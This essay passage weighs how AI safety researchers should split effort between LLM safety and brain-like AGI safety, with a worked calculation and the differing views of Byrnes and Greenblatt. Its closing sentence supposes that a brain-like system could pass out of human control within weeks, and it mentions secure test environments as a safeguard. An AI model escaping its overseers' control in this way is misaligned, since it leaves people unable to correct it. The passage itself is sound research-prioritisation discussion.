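Most AI safety work focuses on LLMs, although some people in the field admit that AGI may well need a different design. Byrnes wrote in 2023 that the kindest explanation is that the LLM scenario is more urgent and easier to work on.

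A rough sum shows how much those reasons have to justify. Suppose 95 of every 100 safety researchers work on LLMs and 5 on brain-like AGI, and each doubling of the number working on a problem brings the same benefit. The value of one more researcher is then the chance that the problem is the real one, divided by the number already working on it. If $p$ is the chance that LLMs reach AGI first, the two choices are equally good when

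$$\frac{p}{95} = \frac{1-p}{5} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.95$$

For someone who puts $p$ at 80%, another researcher would do almost five times as much good working on brain-like AGI as on LLMs. But researchers can run experiments on LLMs today, while work on brain-like AGI is mostly theory about a system nobody has built. If this makes work on LLMs five times as productive, the advantage disappears. Someone who expects LLMs to become dangerous soon might also leave safety work on brain-like AGI until later, because it can't help if LLMs become dangerous first.

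Byrnes supports more work on LLM safety, but he objects to postponing work on the safety of brain-like AGI. He says that work should start now even if brain-like AGI is 25 years away, because people plan that far ahead for retirement and climate change, and researchers can already study the brain. Some projects, such as secure test environments and ways to check a system that learns while in use, would be useful for either kind of system.

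How long the rest can wait depends mainly on whether weak versions come first. If Greenblatt is right that an inefficient brain-like system would run on a large cluster for more than a year before a cheap one existed, researchers could switch to studying it when it appeared and test their ideas on it. On Byrnes's account, they might have only weeks between the first version worth studying and one they could no longer control.
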